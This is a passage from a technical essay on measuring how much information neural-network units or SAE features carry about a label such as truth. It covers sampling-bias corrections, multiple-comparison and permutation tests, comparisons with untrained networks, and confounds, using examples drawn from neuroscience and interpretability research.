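The most direct correction is to compute the bias from the formula and subtract it, but nobody knows Rₛ. Counting only the responses that occurred underestimates it, since rare responses may not have appeared yet, so Panzeri and Treves proposed a Bayesian method for estimating it. Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues (2009), in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, tested the resulting correction on simulated recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, with 36 possible responses to 102 movie scenes. The bias became negligible at roughly 100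 samples per scene for every possible response without the correction, and at about three with it. *Entropy and inference, revisited* calls the first-order correction "a disaster" when there are far fewer samples than possible responses.

Another approach is to shuffle the labels many times, which removes any real relation, and recompute the estimate each time. The average of these estimates approximates the bias when there is no information. Subtracting it works very well for a useless unit but removes too much for an informative one. Suppose a perfect unit uses ten of its 20 bins only for true statements and the other ten only for false ones. On 200 balanced samples, its plug-in estimate is exactly 1 bit, which is correct. After shuffling, every bin can occur with either label, so the shuffled estimate is about 0.07 bits and the "corrected" value is 0.93. Magri and colleagues found severe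 underestimates of this kind in their simulation. They got much better results by applying another correction first and using shuffles only to remove the remaining bias. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* (2017) defends simple subtraction on the grounds that its error is conservative when the true information is high and smaller when the true information is low.

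*Quadratic extrapolation* uses the data to measure how the error shrinks. It assumes that

I_plug-in(N) = I_true + a/N + b/N²

with unknown constants a and b. The researcher computes the estimate on all the data, on halves and on quarters, averages the estimates for each size, and solves for the value at infinite N:

I_true = [8 I(N) − 6 I(N/2) + I(N/4)] / 3

For the useless unit, the first-order formula predicts errors of 0.069, 0.137 and 0.274 bits for 200, 100 and 50 samples, and extrapolating from these values gives zero. In the simulation by Magri and colleagues, extrapolation did about as well as the analytic correction. It fails when the quarters of the data contain too few samples for a quadratic to describe the error, and it can amplify noise because it subtracts noisy estimates from one another.

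All these corrections add variance to the estimate. Ince and colleagues therefore recommend against correcting when testing only whether any relation exists. A test that compares the plug-in estimate with its values on shuffled data is unaffected by the bias, because both contain it, and the test has more power without the added variance. Corrections are essential for comparing amounts of information.

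### Learning from repeated responses

The *Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek estimator* (NSB) is designed for samples in which many possible responses never appear. It is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior over the possible response probabilities and updates it on the data. The usual priors nearly fix the entropy before any data arrive, which leads to confident but wrong estimates. NSB therefore combines many such priors so that every entropy from zero to the maximum is about equally likely at the start.

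Repeated responses in a sample help estimate how much unseen responses contribute to the entropy. Suppose a unit's responses are all equally likely, and 100 samples contain 5 pairs of identical responses. There are 4,950 pairs of samples, so about one pair in 990 matches, which suggests about 990 possible responses and an entropy of about 10 bits. The plug-in estimate from 100 samples cannot exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

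*Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (Hernández, Roman and Nemenman, 2022) shows that NSB and a related estimator depend mostly on the plug-in entropy, the number of repeats and how the repeats are spread over the responses. If there are no repeats, estimation is impossible. If there are some, the estimate still depends on the assumptions built into the estimator about rare responses, such as whether their probabilities fall off quickly or slowly, and no estimator is unbiased for every distribution. *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (Jiao, Venkat and colleagues, 2014) shows that, in the worst case, the plug-in estimate of entropy for K possible responses needs many more than K samples, and the best possible estimator needs many more than K/ln K. For a million responses, this is an improvement by a factor of about 14, but the number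 of samples needed is still large.

Mutual information poses a further difficulty because it is a difference between entropies. If a researcher estimates each entropy separately, the data may favour one prior for H(r) and an incompatible one for H(r|s), and the result can even be negative. Hernández and Samengo (2019), in *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples*, avoid this problem when the label has few values and the response has many, as in the truth example. Their prior describes how strongly the probability of each label varies from one response to another. For a balanced binary label, only responses that occur more than once provide evidence about this variation. If two samples with the same response nearly always share a label, the response is informative, and if they share it only half the time, it probably isn't. The method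 therefore needs enough samples for some responses to repeat.

These corrections have not always been sufficient on real recordings. Dimitrov, Cummins and colleagues (2014), in *Inhibition does not affect the timing code for vocalizations*, estimated how much neurons in the mouse midbrain convey about which of 14 calls the animal hears, and how this depends on precise timing. They tried the analytic correction, quadratic extrapolation, NSB and shuffle-based versions of them. All of these lowered the estimates, but the estimates still rose with the number of response classes, even on random data that contained no information. *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision* (2023) describes the same problem with NSB and adds a shuffle subtraction to address it. If a conclusion depends on a trend across bin sizes, it is therefore worth checking whether random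 data produce the same trend.

### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimators can handle continuous activity without bins. For each sample, they find the distance to a close neighbour, measured on both variables together, then count how many samples lie within that distance on each variable alone. If the variables are unrelated, closeness on one doesn't predict closeness on the other, so many samples are close on one variable and far away on the other. Such samples are rare when the variables are strongly related.

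Nearest-neighbour estimation works well in a few dimensions, where the density of samples changes little between neighbours, but in many dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far apart. Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, tested the most common version on pairs of variables that shared 1 bit through a single dimension, with up to 10,000 samples. It failed once each variable had 13 or more dimensions. On images of digits and on a language model's vectors for proteins, it underestimated the information by different amounts, so even a comparison between the datasets would have been misleading. A single unit has only one dimension, but SAE features are exactly zero on most inputs, which violates the method's assumption that activity is continuous. They need a version that allows for ties.

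### What neuroscientists do now

*MINT* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolbox that illustrates current practice well. The toolbox computes the plug-in estimate by default and offers six bias corrections. Lorenz and colleagues recommend this direct approach for the joint activity of up to two or three neurons. The number of possible joint responses grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With five bins per neuron, there are 125 possible responses for three neurons and almost 10 million for ten.

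Beyond that, they advise reducing the number of dimensions first, either by keeping only the few directions in which the activity varies most or by training a decoder to predict the variable and measuring the information in its predictions. The decoder is usually better if the informative directions aren't the ones with the most variation. Both methods can lose information. In recordings from mouse auditory cortex, estimates made directly from single cells' activity were about 20% higher than estimates from decoders. In the hippocampus, the estimate of information about a mouse's position was about 80% higher with a nonlinear decoder than with a linear one.

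Lorenz and colleagues also recommend trying the candidate estimators on synthetic data that resemble the experiment. Because the researcher knows how much information the synthetic data contain, they can see which estimator recovers it with the available number of samples. This advice applies equally to artificial networks.

### When every response is different

*Limitations to Estimating Mutual Information in Large Neural Populations* (Mölter and Goodhill, 2020) describes the most extreme failure of the plug-in estimate. If no pattern of activity occurs twice in the sample, each pattern appears to identify its stimulus with certainty. The estimate of H(s|r) is then zero, so the estimated information equals H(s), the entropy of the stimulus, whatever the true relation between stimulus and activity.

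They prove that this becomes almost certain as populations grow, provided that for any two stimuli a large enough group of neurons adds only independent noise. This can happen even if every neuron responds to some stimulus, so removing useless neurons beforehand doesn't solve the problem. It also doesn't take many units. Thirty units that behave like independent coin tosses have about a billion joint patterns, and the chance that any two of 1,000 statements share a pattern is less than 1 in 2,000. The plug-in estimate of these units' information about truth would therefore almost certainly be the full 1 bit.

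Shuffling the labels exposes the error, since the shuffled data also give 1 bit, but it doesn't provide a reliable correction. Subtracting 1 from 1 gives zero for the coin-tossing units, and it would also give zero for thirty units that together determined truth perfectly. The researcher can't distinguish these cases from the table of patterns and labels alone, and has to assume something about which patterns resemble each other, as decoders do.

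### What a sample can guarantee

A researcher might settle for less than an accurate estimate and only ask for a safe minimum. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound which is correct with a probability of at least 99%, whatever distribution the samples come from. They prove that, for N of at least 50, such a bound will with a probability of at least 96% be no larger than

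2 ln N + 5 nats

A nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits. The limit is 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million.

The reason is again that rare outcomes do not repeat. Suppose one variable has an enormous number of rare values and another has only a few hundred times N². In a sample of size N, the rare values of either variable will probably all be different, so the two samples look alike. But the second variable's entropy is only of order ln N, so a method that guarantees a minimum for both variables cannot return a larger number, even when the data come from the first. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, so a guaranteed minimum for mutual information is also one for entropy and has the same limit.

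This limit is serious for anyone measuring how much information a whole layer preserves about its input or shares with another layer, since these quantities could be hundreds of bits. A method can still produce an estimate above this limit, and the estimate can be right, but only assumptions about the distribution can justify confidence in it.

For a binary label and either one unit or a whole layer, the theorem hardly matters, because the true mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit. Useful guarantees are easy to obtain. Suppose a researcher decides in advance to read "active" as "true", and this reading of the truth unit is correct for 900 of 1,000 new statements, half of them true. With 99% confidence, its real accuracy is at least 87%. A guess that is right 87% of the time leaves at most 0.56 bits of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, so the unit carries at least 0.44 bits. This bound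 requires no assumption about how the unit's activity is distributed.

### Decoders on held-out data

The same idea works for more complicated decoders. The bound that Pimentel and colleagues used for probes, H(s) − H_q(s|r), holds for any decoder q. If a researcher trains q on one part of the data and measures its average loss on another, the resulting estimate is, in expectation, no higher than the true information. It therefore tends to be too low, while the plug-in estimate tends to be too high. A decoder that learned a separate probability for each of the useless unit's 20 bins from 200 samples would typically score a few hundredths of a bit below zero on new data, because it would have fitted noise that does not recur.

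"In expectation" matters here. A single test set can be lucky, so the score still needs a margin of error. The researcher also has to know H(s), which is easy with a balanced label. If H(s) itself comes from a model, as it must when s is something like an image, the estimate becomes a difference between two upper bounds and is no longer a bound in either direction, as McAllester and Stratos point out. And the protection disappears if the researcher tries many decoders on the test data and keeps the best. (Selecting the best of many units raises the estimate in a similar way, whatever the estimator.)

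Some researchers instead tabulate the decoder's guesses against the correct answers and compute the plug-in information from that table, which brings back some upward bias. The bias is tiny with two labels, but with 12 mouse positions, as in the hippocampal data, the formula gives a bias of up to 0.09 bits for 1,000 test samples.

Held-out decoding seems to me the natural default

 for most encoding claims, since an error towards too little information is less likely to produce a false one.

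### Neural-network estimators

Many researchers now use neural networks to estimate the mutual information between two high-dimensional variables, such as two layers. A common method trains a network, the *critic*, to distinguish real pairs of values from randomly matched ones. The better it can do this, the more information the variables must share. In one popular version, InfoNCE, the critic learns to pick the real partner out of a batch, so the estimate can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128.

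Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, point out that developers often test such estimators with unlimited fresh data, which hides overfitting. With a fixed dataset, the estimate on the training data rose past the true value with no visible sign, while the estimate on held-out data rose and then collapsed. Abdelaleem and colleagues stop training when the held-out estimate peaks and report the training estimate from that point. They then repeat the procedure on smaller and smaller subsets and extrapolate to infinite data. If the trend isn't close to a straight line, they advise reporting that the estimation failed.

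This method worked well when the variables were related through a small number of hidden dimensions. For two 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits through 10 hidden dimensions, 256 samples were enough. For noisy images of digits, the method gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples, against a true value of about 3.3. But when the 4 bits were spread over 100 hidden dimensions, it recovered only part of them from about 100,000 samples. The reported value also comes from the training data, so it lacks the protection against overfitting that a held-out score would give.

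*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared three families of estimators and found that none was best in every setting. In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than critics, especially when the true information was high, and needed much less computation. Critics worked with as few as 500 samples if the information was low, but could not measure high values. Estimators built on generative models, which learn the distribution of the data, scaled best to high values and many dimensions, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little. All of them did much worse after an invertible transformation of the data, which leaves the true information unchanged. These results give no reason to prefer a neural network to a histogram or a simple decoder for estimating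 the information between a single unit and a label.

### What a paper should report

Readers can judge the first premise of the encoding claim only if they can redo the calculation. For a plug-in estimate, they need the number of samples for each value of the variable, the number of bins and the rule for placing them, and the result before and after any correction. The estimate from shuffled data is also useful because it shows what the method gives when the unit and the variable are unrelated.

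Two other easy checks are to repeat the estimate on half of the data and to change the number of bins. If the estimate rises when the data shrink, it still mostly reflects the sample size. If it rises with the number of bins, the finer bins may have revealed real information, and synthetic data with the same number of samples can help check this.

For a decoder, a paper should state which data trained it, which data the researcher used to choose its settings, and which data the researcher used to score it. The paper should also report the entropy of the label in the test set. For a neural estimator, it should also show the training and held-out curves and state what would have counted as failure.

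For the truth unit, the estimated mutual information is 0.531 bits, based on 500 true and 500 false statements, with two bins and a threshold chosen in advance. The expected bias is 0.0007 bits, and the lower bound at 99% confidence is 0.44 bits.

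## Could the same value arise by chance or in an untrained network?

The corrections for limited sampling assume that the researcher picked the unit before looking at the data, but researchers often measure thousands of units and report the one with the highest score. The second premise of the encoding claim is that this score is higher than the same search would produce if no unit had any real relation to the variable, or if the network were untrained.

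### The best of many useless units

The earlier example had a useless unit with 20 bins, a balanced true-or-false label and 200 samples. When a unit and a label are independent, the plug-in estimate multiplied by 2N ln 2 approximately follows a *chi-squared distribution*, whose shape depends only on its degrees of freedom. Here there are (20 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 19 degrees of freedom, and the mean of the distribution equals that number. Since 2N ln 2 is 277, the average estimate is 19/277 = 0.069 bits, which agrees with the bias formula.

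Suppose a network has 10,000 units like this, all useless. The best of them should score close to the value that a single useless unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding. With 19 degrees of freedom this value is 50.8, which converts to 50.8/277 = 0.183 bits. The best score varies between searches but is typically around 0.18 to 0.19 bits. Subtracting the average bias still leaves about 0.12 bits, which is what a unit would carry if it agreed with the label on 70% of inputs.

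A conventional significance test doesn't help if the researcher ignores how many units were searched. At the 5% level, the threshold for a single unit is 0.109 bits, and about 500 of the 10,000 useless units exceed it. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to 0.214 bits, which a useless unit would reach with a probability of 0.000005, and keeps the chance of any false positives below 5%. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the units reported, which may be enough for a first search if someone will retest the results.

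The number of tests includes every variable that the researcher tried. With 100 labels and 10,000 units there are a million pairs, and the highest-scoring pair would reach about 0.23 bits even if no unit were related to any label. More data reduces these chance scores much more than a narrower search does. With 10,000 samples, the highest score among 10,000 unrelated units is only 0.004 bits.

With two bins and 1,000 statements, as for the truth unit, the best of 10,000 useless units would score about 0.011 bits. So selection among useless units can't explain the truth unit's 0.531 bits, provided the statements are independent samples.

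### Permutation tests

The chi-squared approximation becomes unreliable when some combinations of bin and label are rare. A *permutation test* avoids it by comparing the real score with the scores from B random shuffles of the labels. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to the top and bottom counts the real arrangement as one of the possible ones, so p is never zero. The smallest possible value is 1/(B + 1), so a search over many units needs many shuffles. To reach the Bonferroni level for 10,000 units, each unit would need at least 199,999 shuffles.

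The *max-statistic* correction takes much less computation. The researcher shuffles the labels, scores every unit against the same shuffled labels, and records only the highest score. A thousand repetitions are plenty. A unit is significant at the 5% level if its real score exceeds 95% of these maxima. This correction also accounts for similarity between units. If the 10,000 units were near copies of a single unit, the maximum would be hardly higher than one unit's score, and a Bonferroni correction would be far too strict.

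### Choosing and measuring on different data

Even if a unit passes such a test, its estimated information is probably too high. Suppose 100 units each carry 0.05 bits, measured with the same 20 bins and 200 samples and with independent noise. After the average bias is removed, their estimates still have a standard deviation of about 0.035 bits, and the highest is about 0.14 bits. A researcher who reported this unit as the network's specialist would give nearly three times its true information, and would be wrong to single it out because the other units carry just as much.

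The remedy is to choose the unit on one part of the data and measure it on another. The highest-scoring uninformative unit then falls to an average of 0.069 bits on 200 new samples, and to zero after correction. Every choice that depends on the labels, including the layer, the bins and the threshold, must be made using only the first part. Brain imaging had this problem in the 2000s, when researchers used the same data to select brain regions and to measure how strongly their activity correlated with behaviour, and reported very high correlations.

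### When samples depend on one another

These tests all treat the samples as independent. Suppose the 200 samples are tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads) from ten documents, 20 from each, and that five documents are true and five are false. Suppose also that a unit unrelated to truth has two equally likely states and stays in one state throughout each document. The 200 samples then provide only ten independent observations.

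For an ordinary test at the 5% level that counts 200 observations, the significance threshold is 0.014 bits. The useless unit stays below this only when it is active in equally many true and false documents, which happens 25% of the time, so the test gives a false positive the other 75% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 units lowers the rate to 36%, which still gives about 3,600 false positives. Real units are rarely this constant, but one that tracks a document's topic or language may come close.

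The researcher should shuffle labels between whole documents and keep each document entirely in either the training or the test data. Otherwise a decoder can score well just by recognising the document. These steps aren't enough if the search uses too few documents. With ten documents, about 20 out of 10,000 useless units would match every label by chance.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when recordings drift. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* explains that firing rates and behaviour both change slowly over a session, so successive time points and trials are not independent, and neither are neurons recorded at the same time. Two unrelated signals that both drift will often appear strongly related. The article describes a satirical study in which Meijer correlated the activity of mouse neurons with cryptocurrency prices.

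*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) compared several tests on simulated drifting signals, some of which were genuinely related. One of the best was the "pseudosession method", which works when the experimenter generates one of the signals at random, such as a sequence of stimuli. The experimenter generates many more sequences by the same random procedure and checks whether the neuron's activity fits the sequence the animal saw better than it fits the others. The neuron's drift is the same in every comparison, so it can't produce a false positive.

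People who study language models can often avoid the problem by running each statement as a separate input. But 1,000 statements built from 20 templates may provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent samples.

### A search through a medical model

Knauer and Rodner recently ran such a search on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. They gave it emergency-department records for four tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would need intensive care within 12 hours. They compared 2,304 neurons with the patients' diagnostic codes and scored each pair in two ways. A neuron's *saliency* for a diagnosis is −log of the share of neurons that have at least as much mutual information with that diagnosis as it does. Its *selectivity* is this saliency divided by the sum of its saliencies for all the diagnoses.

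For each task, they tested the pair that best combined the two, and the result was significant for two of the four tasks. For intensive care, the neuron's selectivity for congenital malformations was 0.73, the highest value they found. For hospitalisation, another neuron's selectivity for transport accidents was 0.62. For the other two tasks, the selectivity of the chosen pair was 0.53 and 0.30.

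The saliency score provides little evidence, because it only measures rank. Some neuron always has the most information about a given diagnosis, and it gets the maximum score of log 2,304 = 7.74 even if every neuron is noise. Saliency also can't become significant in Knauer and Rodner's test, because a rank among 2,304 neurons never gives a p-value below 1/2,304, and the correction multiplies that value by twice the number of neuron–diagnosis pairs. The evidence therefore has to come from selectivity, as they acknowledge.

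The p-value for selectivity assumes that a neuron's scores for different diagnoses are independent, but they are not, because the diagnostic codes form a hierarchy. For example, every patient with cardiogenic shock also counts as a patient with shock. Knauer and Rodner list this as a limitation, along with the scarcity of data for some diagnoses. I therefore put little weight on the reported p-value of 0.000002 for congenital malformations.

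In *ConceptTracer*, the same group (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) replaced the test with a permutation test that uses a max-statistic correction. They shuffle the patients' complete sets of diagnoses, which keeps the hierarchy intact, and leave out diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases. They also define saliency as the normalised mutual information itself, not as a rank. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective. The leading results no longer included congenital malformations or transport accidents, and now included depressive episodes and heart failure. The group had also moved to a newer version of TabPFN, so the better test may not be the only reason for the change.

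Even a well-designed permutation test only compares the real labels with shuffled ones. Hospital records are related to diagnoses before any network processes them, so an untrained TabPFN would very probably also contain neurons that pass the test.

### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal predicted the social content. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for multiple comparisons, to show what could happen without the correction.

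*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT. It gives the model random weights, runs 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averages the activity over each sentence. Some directions in the activity correlate with whether the review is positive, at p < 0.05 without correction. A probe trained on the activity also predicts the sentiment better than chance.

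These two results have different causes. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe's success is probably real, because the random network does process the sentences, whereas the salmon had no access to the photographs. Sentiment depends heavily on which words a review contains, and each word has a consistent effect on the activity even when the weights are random.

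The paper separates what a network has learned from what its input provides by using the p-value formula above with random networks instead of shuffled labels. The researcher randomises the weights B times, repeats the whole analysis on each version, and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network. With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

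The paper applies this to three tasks, with 100 random networks each:

| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech, BERT | Better, most of all in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160m | Much better | The final layers are significantly better |

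In the test on places, the random networks kept the trained model's *embeddings*, the vectors it assigns to each token before any further processing. A linear probe on the embeddings alone already explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers slightly improved it. Most of the information about location was therefore already in the embeddings, and the comparison measured what the later layers added. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the result of that test. Its advantage over the random versions grew towards the later layers, and averaging over the words of a sentence may hide how BERT uses their order.

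*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts failures of this kind into four groups. *Estimation error* includes noise and missing corrections. *Misspecification* occurs when no explanation of the permitted kind fits well, as when a researcher looks for a single truth unit in a model that represents truth across many units. *Non-identifiability* occurs when incompatible explanations fit equally well, as they would if every true statement in the sample had a confident style and no false one did. The fourth is a mismatch between what a researcher measured and what they claim, such as treating decodability as evidence that the network computes the variable. Comparisons with random networks help most with this fourth failure. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest problem and points out that causal methods can also produce explanations for random networks.

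### Interpretable features without learning

SAE features often look more convincing than neurons because many of them have a simple description. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this depends on what the model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activate it, then used the description to judge whether the feature is active on marked words in other texts.

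These scores were similar for trained and random networks in the larger models, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the same word no longer had a consistent effect, and the scores fell to near chance. This fits the explanation of the film-review result, that random networks preserve word identity and that this is enough to make many features interpretable.

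Heap and colleagues did separate trained networks from random ones with a different measure, the entropy of the tokens on which each feature is most active. This was low in random networks, where many features respond to only one token or a few. In trained networks it rose in later layers, where a feature is more likely to respond to many different tokens. They claim only that average interpretability scores fail to show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more. For example, a feature in a random network that is active on the word "Paris" would get a good description, and would have some mutual information with whether a text is about France.

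The SAE can also be partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and constrained the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which assigns each feature a direction in the network's activity. They tested versions that fixed the decoder at random values, kept it close to random values, or fixed the encoder's weights. The best of these came close to ordinary SAEs on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well individual features match known concepts.

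These SAEs were only partly random, since their other parts still learned. Even so, the comparison suggests that a feature can match a concept without having a direction that the model uses. The SAEs for one model had 73,728 features, and with so many to choose from, it may be easy to find a fairly good match for most concepts. Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance.

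### Place cells in networks that don't navigate

The same question is controversial in neuroscience, where researchers name many cells after the variable they respond to. *Place cells* in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular location, *head-direction cells* fire when it faces a particular way, and *border cells* fire when it is near a wall. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) looked for such cells in networks built to recognise objects in photographs.

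In one study, researchers moved a virtual camera around a simulated laboratory, with 289 locations and 24 viewing directions at each, and gave the images to several networks. Linear decoders could recover location, direction and distance to the nearest wall much better than chance, even in networks with random weights. Many units met the criteria that neuroscientists use to identify place, head-direction and border cells, and untrained networks had such units too. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that face-selective units can also arise without training, from random variation in a network's connections.

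Luo and colleagues then excluded the most strongly spatial units and trained new decoders on the rest. The new decoders performed almost as well, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. They concluded that these cell types are inevitable in complex networks and superfluous for spatial cognition.

The journal eLife called the findings important but the direct evidence incomplete. The reviews published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* raise several objections:

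- The simulated room has distinctive walls, so simple visual features could reveal the location. The cells in rodents keep firing in the dark, which a purely visual network cannot explain.
- The units are less well tuned than real cells. Most of the network's tuned units depend on viewing direction, while many hippocampal cells do not. Real head-direction cells also depend only weakly on location, and when visual cues move, their preferred directions rotate together.
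- Decoding a location is not the same as navigating. Other evidence for the role of spatial cells comes from experiments that manipulate them, which the paper does not address.
- It isn't enough to show that a null model produces some spatial tuning. One has to show that the tuning in the brain is no stronger than in the null model.

Luo and colleagues replied that they had offered a null hypothesis that claims about special cell types should have to beat, not a model of the brain, and so did not need to explain every finding about the brain. They planned to test other rooms, and blurred images that are closer to what a rodent sees.

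The last objection seems to me the most important, and it is compatible with the authors' reply. Their networks show that meeting the usual criteria is weak evidence that a cell belongs to a system for navigation. They don't show that cells in the brain are no better than the null model, which would require comparing tuning strength under the same conditions. One reviewer also pointed out that "place cell" describes when a cell fires and need not imply what the cell is for. On that reading, the results cast doubt only on the encoding claim that people often attach to the name.

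### What is an untrained network a null for?

The appropriate null depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights shows what the architecture and the input provide without learning. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers, as in the test on places, shows what those layers contribute. Rotating a layer's activity at random spreads the information differently over the units but leaves a linear probe's performance unchanged. If the best unit after rotation scores as high as the original one, there is little reason to think the original was special.

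*Control tasks*, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, change the labels instead. The researcher compares the probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on random labels that stay fixed for each word, like Voita and Titov's random tags. This comparison exposes a probe that memorises words, but shuffling every label independently would not. The comparison matters less for a single unit with one threshold, because such a simple decoder can memorise very little.

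For the truth unit, a good test would repeat the whole search in 100 random versions of the language model and record the best unit in each. Suppose these best units carry between 0.05 and 0.15 bits about truth. The real unit's 0.531 bits would exceed them all, giving p = 1/101, or about 0.01. Comparing the truth unit with an average random unit, or with the unit at the same position in the random networks, would not account for the search that found it.

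If the random networks scored as high, training would not have created the information, at least in the form the researcher measured, but the trained network might still use it. For example, a unit might happen to respond to the word "not" before training, and later layers might then learn to use its output. The unit would score the same in both networks, even though the trained network would need it to get negated sentences right.

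## Does the information belong to this variable and this unit?

A researcher can credit a unit with encoding the wrong variable even when the unit carries far more information about a label than any unit in an untrained network. The unit may respond to something else that usually accompanies the label. The researcher can also credit the wrong unit if many units share the information or if only a combination of units carries it. The third premise of the encoding claim rules out both errors.

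### A unit that copies colour

The apple example from Pohl and colleagues makes the first error easy to calculate. Take 1,000 apples of a variety in which colour matches ripeness 90% of the time:

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe | 450 | 50 |
| Unripe | 50 | 450 |

A unit that is active on exactly the red apples matches ripeness on 900 of all the apples, so it carries 0.531 bits about ripeness. A second unit responds to ripeness itself but is wrong on a random tenth of the apples. It also carries 0.531 bits, so mutual information with ripeness doesn't distinguish the two units.

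*Conditional mutual information* can. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about s from learning r, for someone who already knows n:

I(s;r|n) = H(s|n) − H(s|r,n)

Here s is ripeness and n is colour. Knowing the colour leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about ripeness. The first unit provides no information about ripeness beyond what the colour provides, so H(s|r,n) is also 0.469 bits and the conditional information is zero.

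The second unit agrees with the colour on 82% of the apples. On these, the two together are right with probability 0.81/0.82, or 0.988, which leaves 0.095 bits. On the other 18% they disagree, and ripeness is a coin toss. This gives

H(s|r,n) = 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits

I(s;r|n) = 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.211 bits

Computing the mutual information separately for red and green apples and averaging the results gives the same numbers. Among the green apples, the colour unit is never active, while the ripeness unit is active on 45 of the 50 ripe ones and 45 of the 450 unripe ones.

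A conditional information of zero doesn't show what the response is for. An animal might judge ripeness by colour alone, and a unit that helped it do so would also have zero information about ripeness given colour.

### What the test set has to vary

Conditioning on colour only works if colour doesn't fully determine ripeness. If every red apple were ripe and every green one unripe, H(s|n) would be zero, and so would the conditional information of every unit, including a perfect ripeness detector. In the sample above, only 100 of the 1,000 apples are exceptions to this pattern.

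A better test set has 250 apples of each kind. Colour then carries no information about ripeness, so the colour unit's ordinary mutual information with ripeness drops to zero, while the ripeness unit's stays at 0.531 bits. In an equivalent test set for the truth unit, each combination of length, topic, style and negation would be equally common among the true and false statements.

This quickly requires too much data. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of statements. Conditioning on all ten has the same problem, because the researcher must estimate a separate table for each combination, and the limited-sampling bias grows in proportion to the number of tables. For the useless unit with 20 bins and 200 samples, conditioning on a single yes-or-no feature would raise the apparent information from 0.069 bits to about 0.14 bits.

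The researcher also has to measure the confound accurately. Suppose someone records the colours in poor light and gets 10% of them wrong at random. The recorded colour then matches ripeness only 82% of the time and carries 0.320 bits about it. The unit that copies the true colour still carries 0.531 bits about ripeness, so 0.211 bits remain after conditioning on the recorded colour. The genuine ripeness unit had the same amount left after conditioning on the true colour.

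Neither balancing nor conditioning helps with a confound that nobody has thought of. Changing one word in a statement partly solves this, because everything the edit doesn't affect stays the same, whether or not the researcher has thought of it. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" have the same length, style and topic, but they differ in how often their words occur together in ordinary text, so a unit that responds to familiar word pairs could be mistaken for one that encodes truth.

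### Number, density and area

Neurons in the parietal cortex change their firing with the number of items an animal sees, and neuroscientists have argued for years about whether these neurons respond to number itself. A picture with more dots usually has more of its area covered, or smaller dots, or tighter spacing. Some of these links follow from arithmetic. The total area of the dots is their number times their average area, so an experimenter can't vary the number while holding both total and average area fixed.

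Experimenters therefore vary number, item size and spacing as independently as possible across pictures, or hold one quantity fixed at a time. With the first method, total area still rises with number, so a researcher would need to condition on area to rule out that a unit tracks area rather than number.

Pohl and colleagues review mixed evidence. Some experiments found responses to number that did not depend on low-level visual features, or on whether the items were seen or heard. But in one brain-imaging study, the number that a region responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items. In another, overlapping regions responded both to number and to the printed size of Arabic numerals. The parietal cortex may therefore represent a general quantity that mixes number with size. To reconcile the findings, Pohl and colleagues suggest that a whole population of neurons represents the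 mixture, and that later areas extract number from it when a task requires it. If so, it would be a mistake to ask which single neuron encodes number.

### Two units and one label

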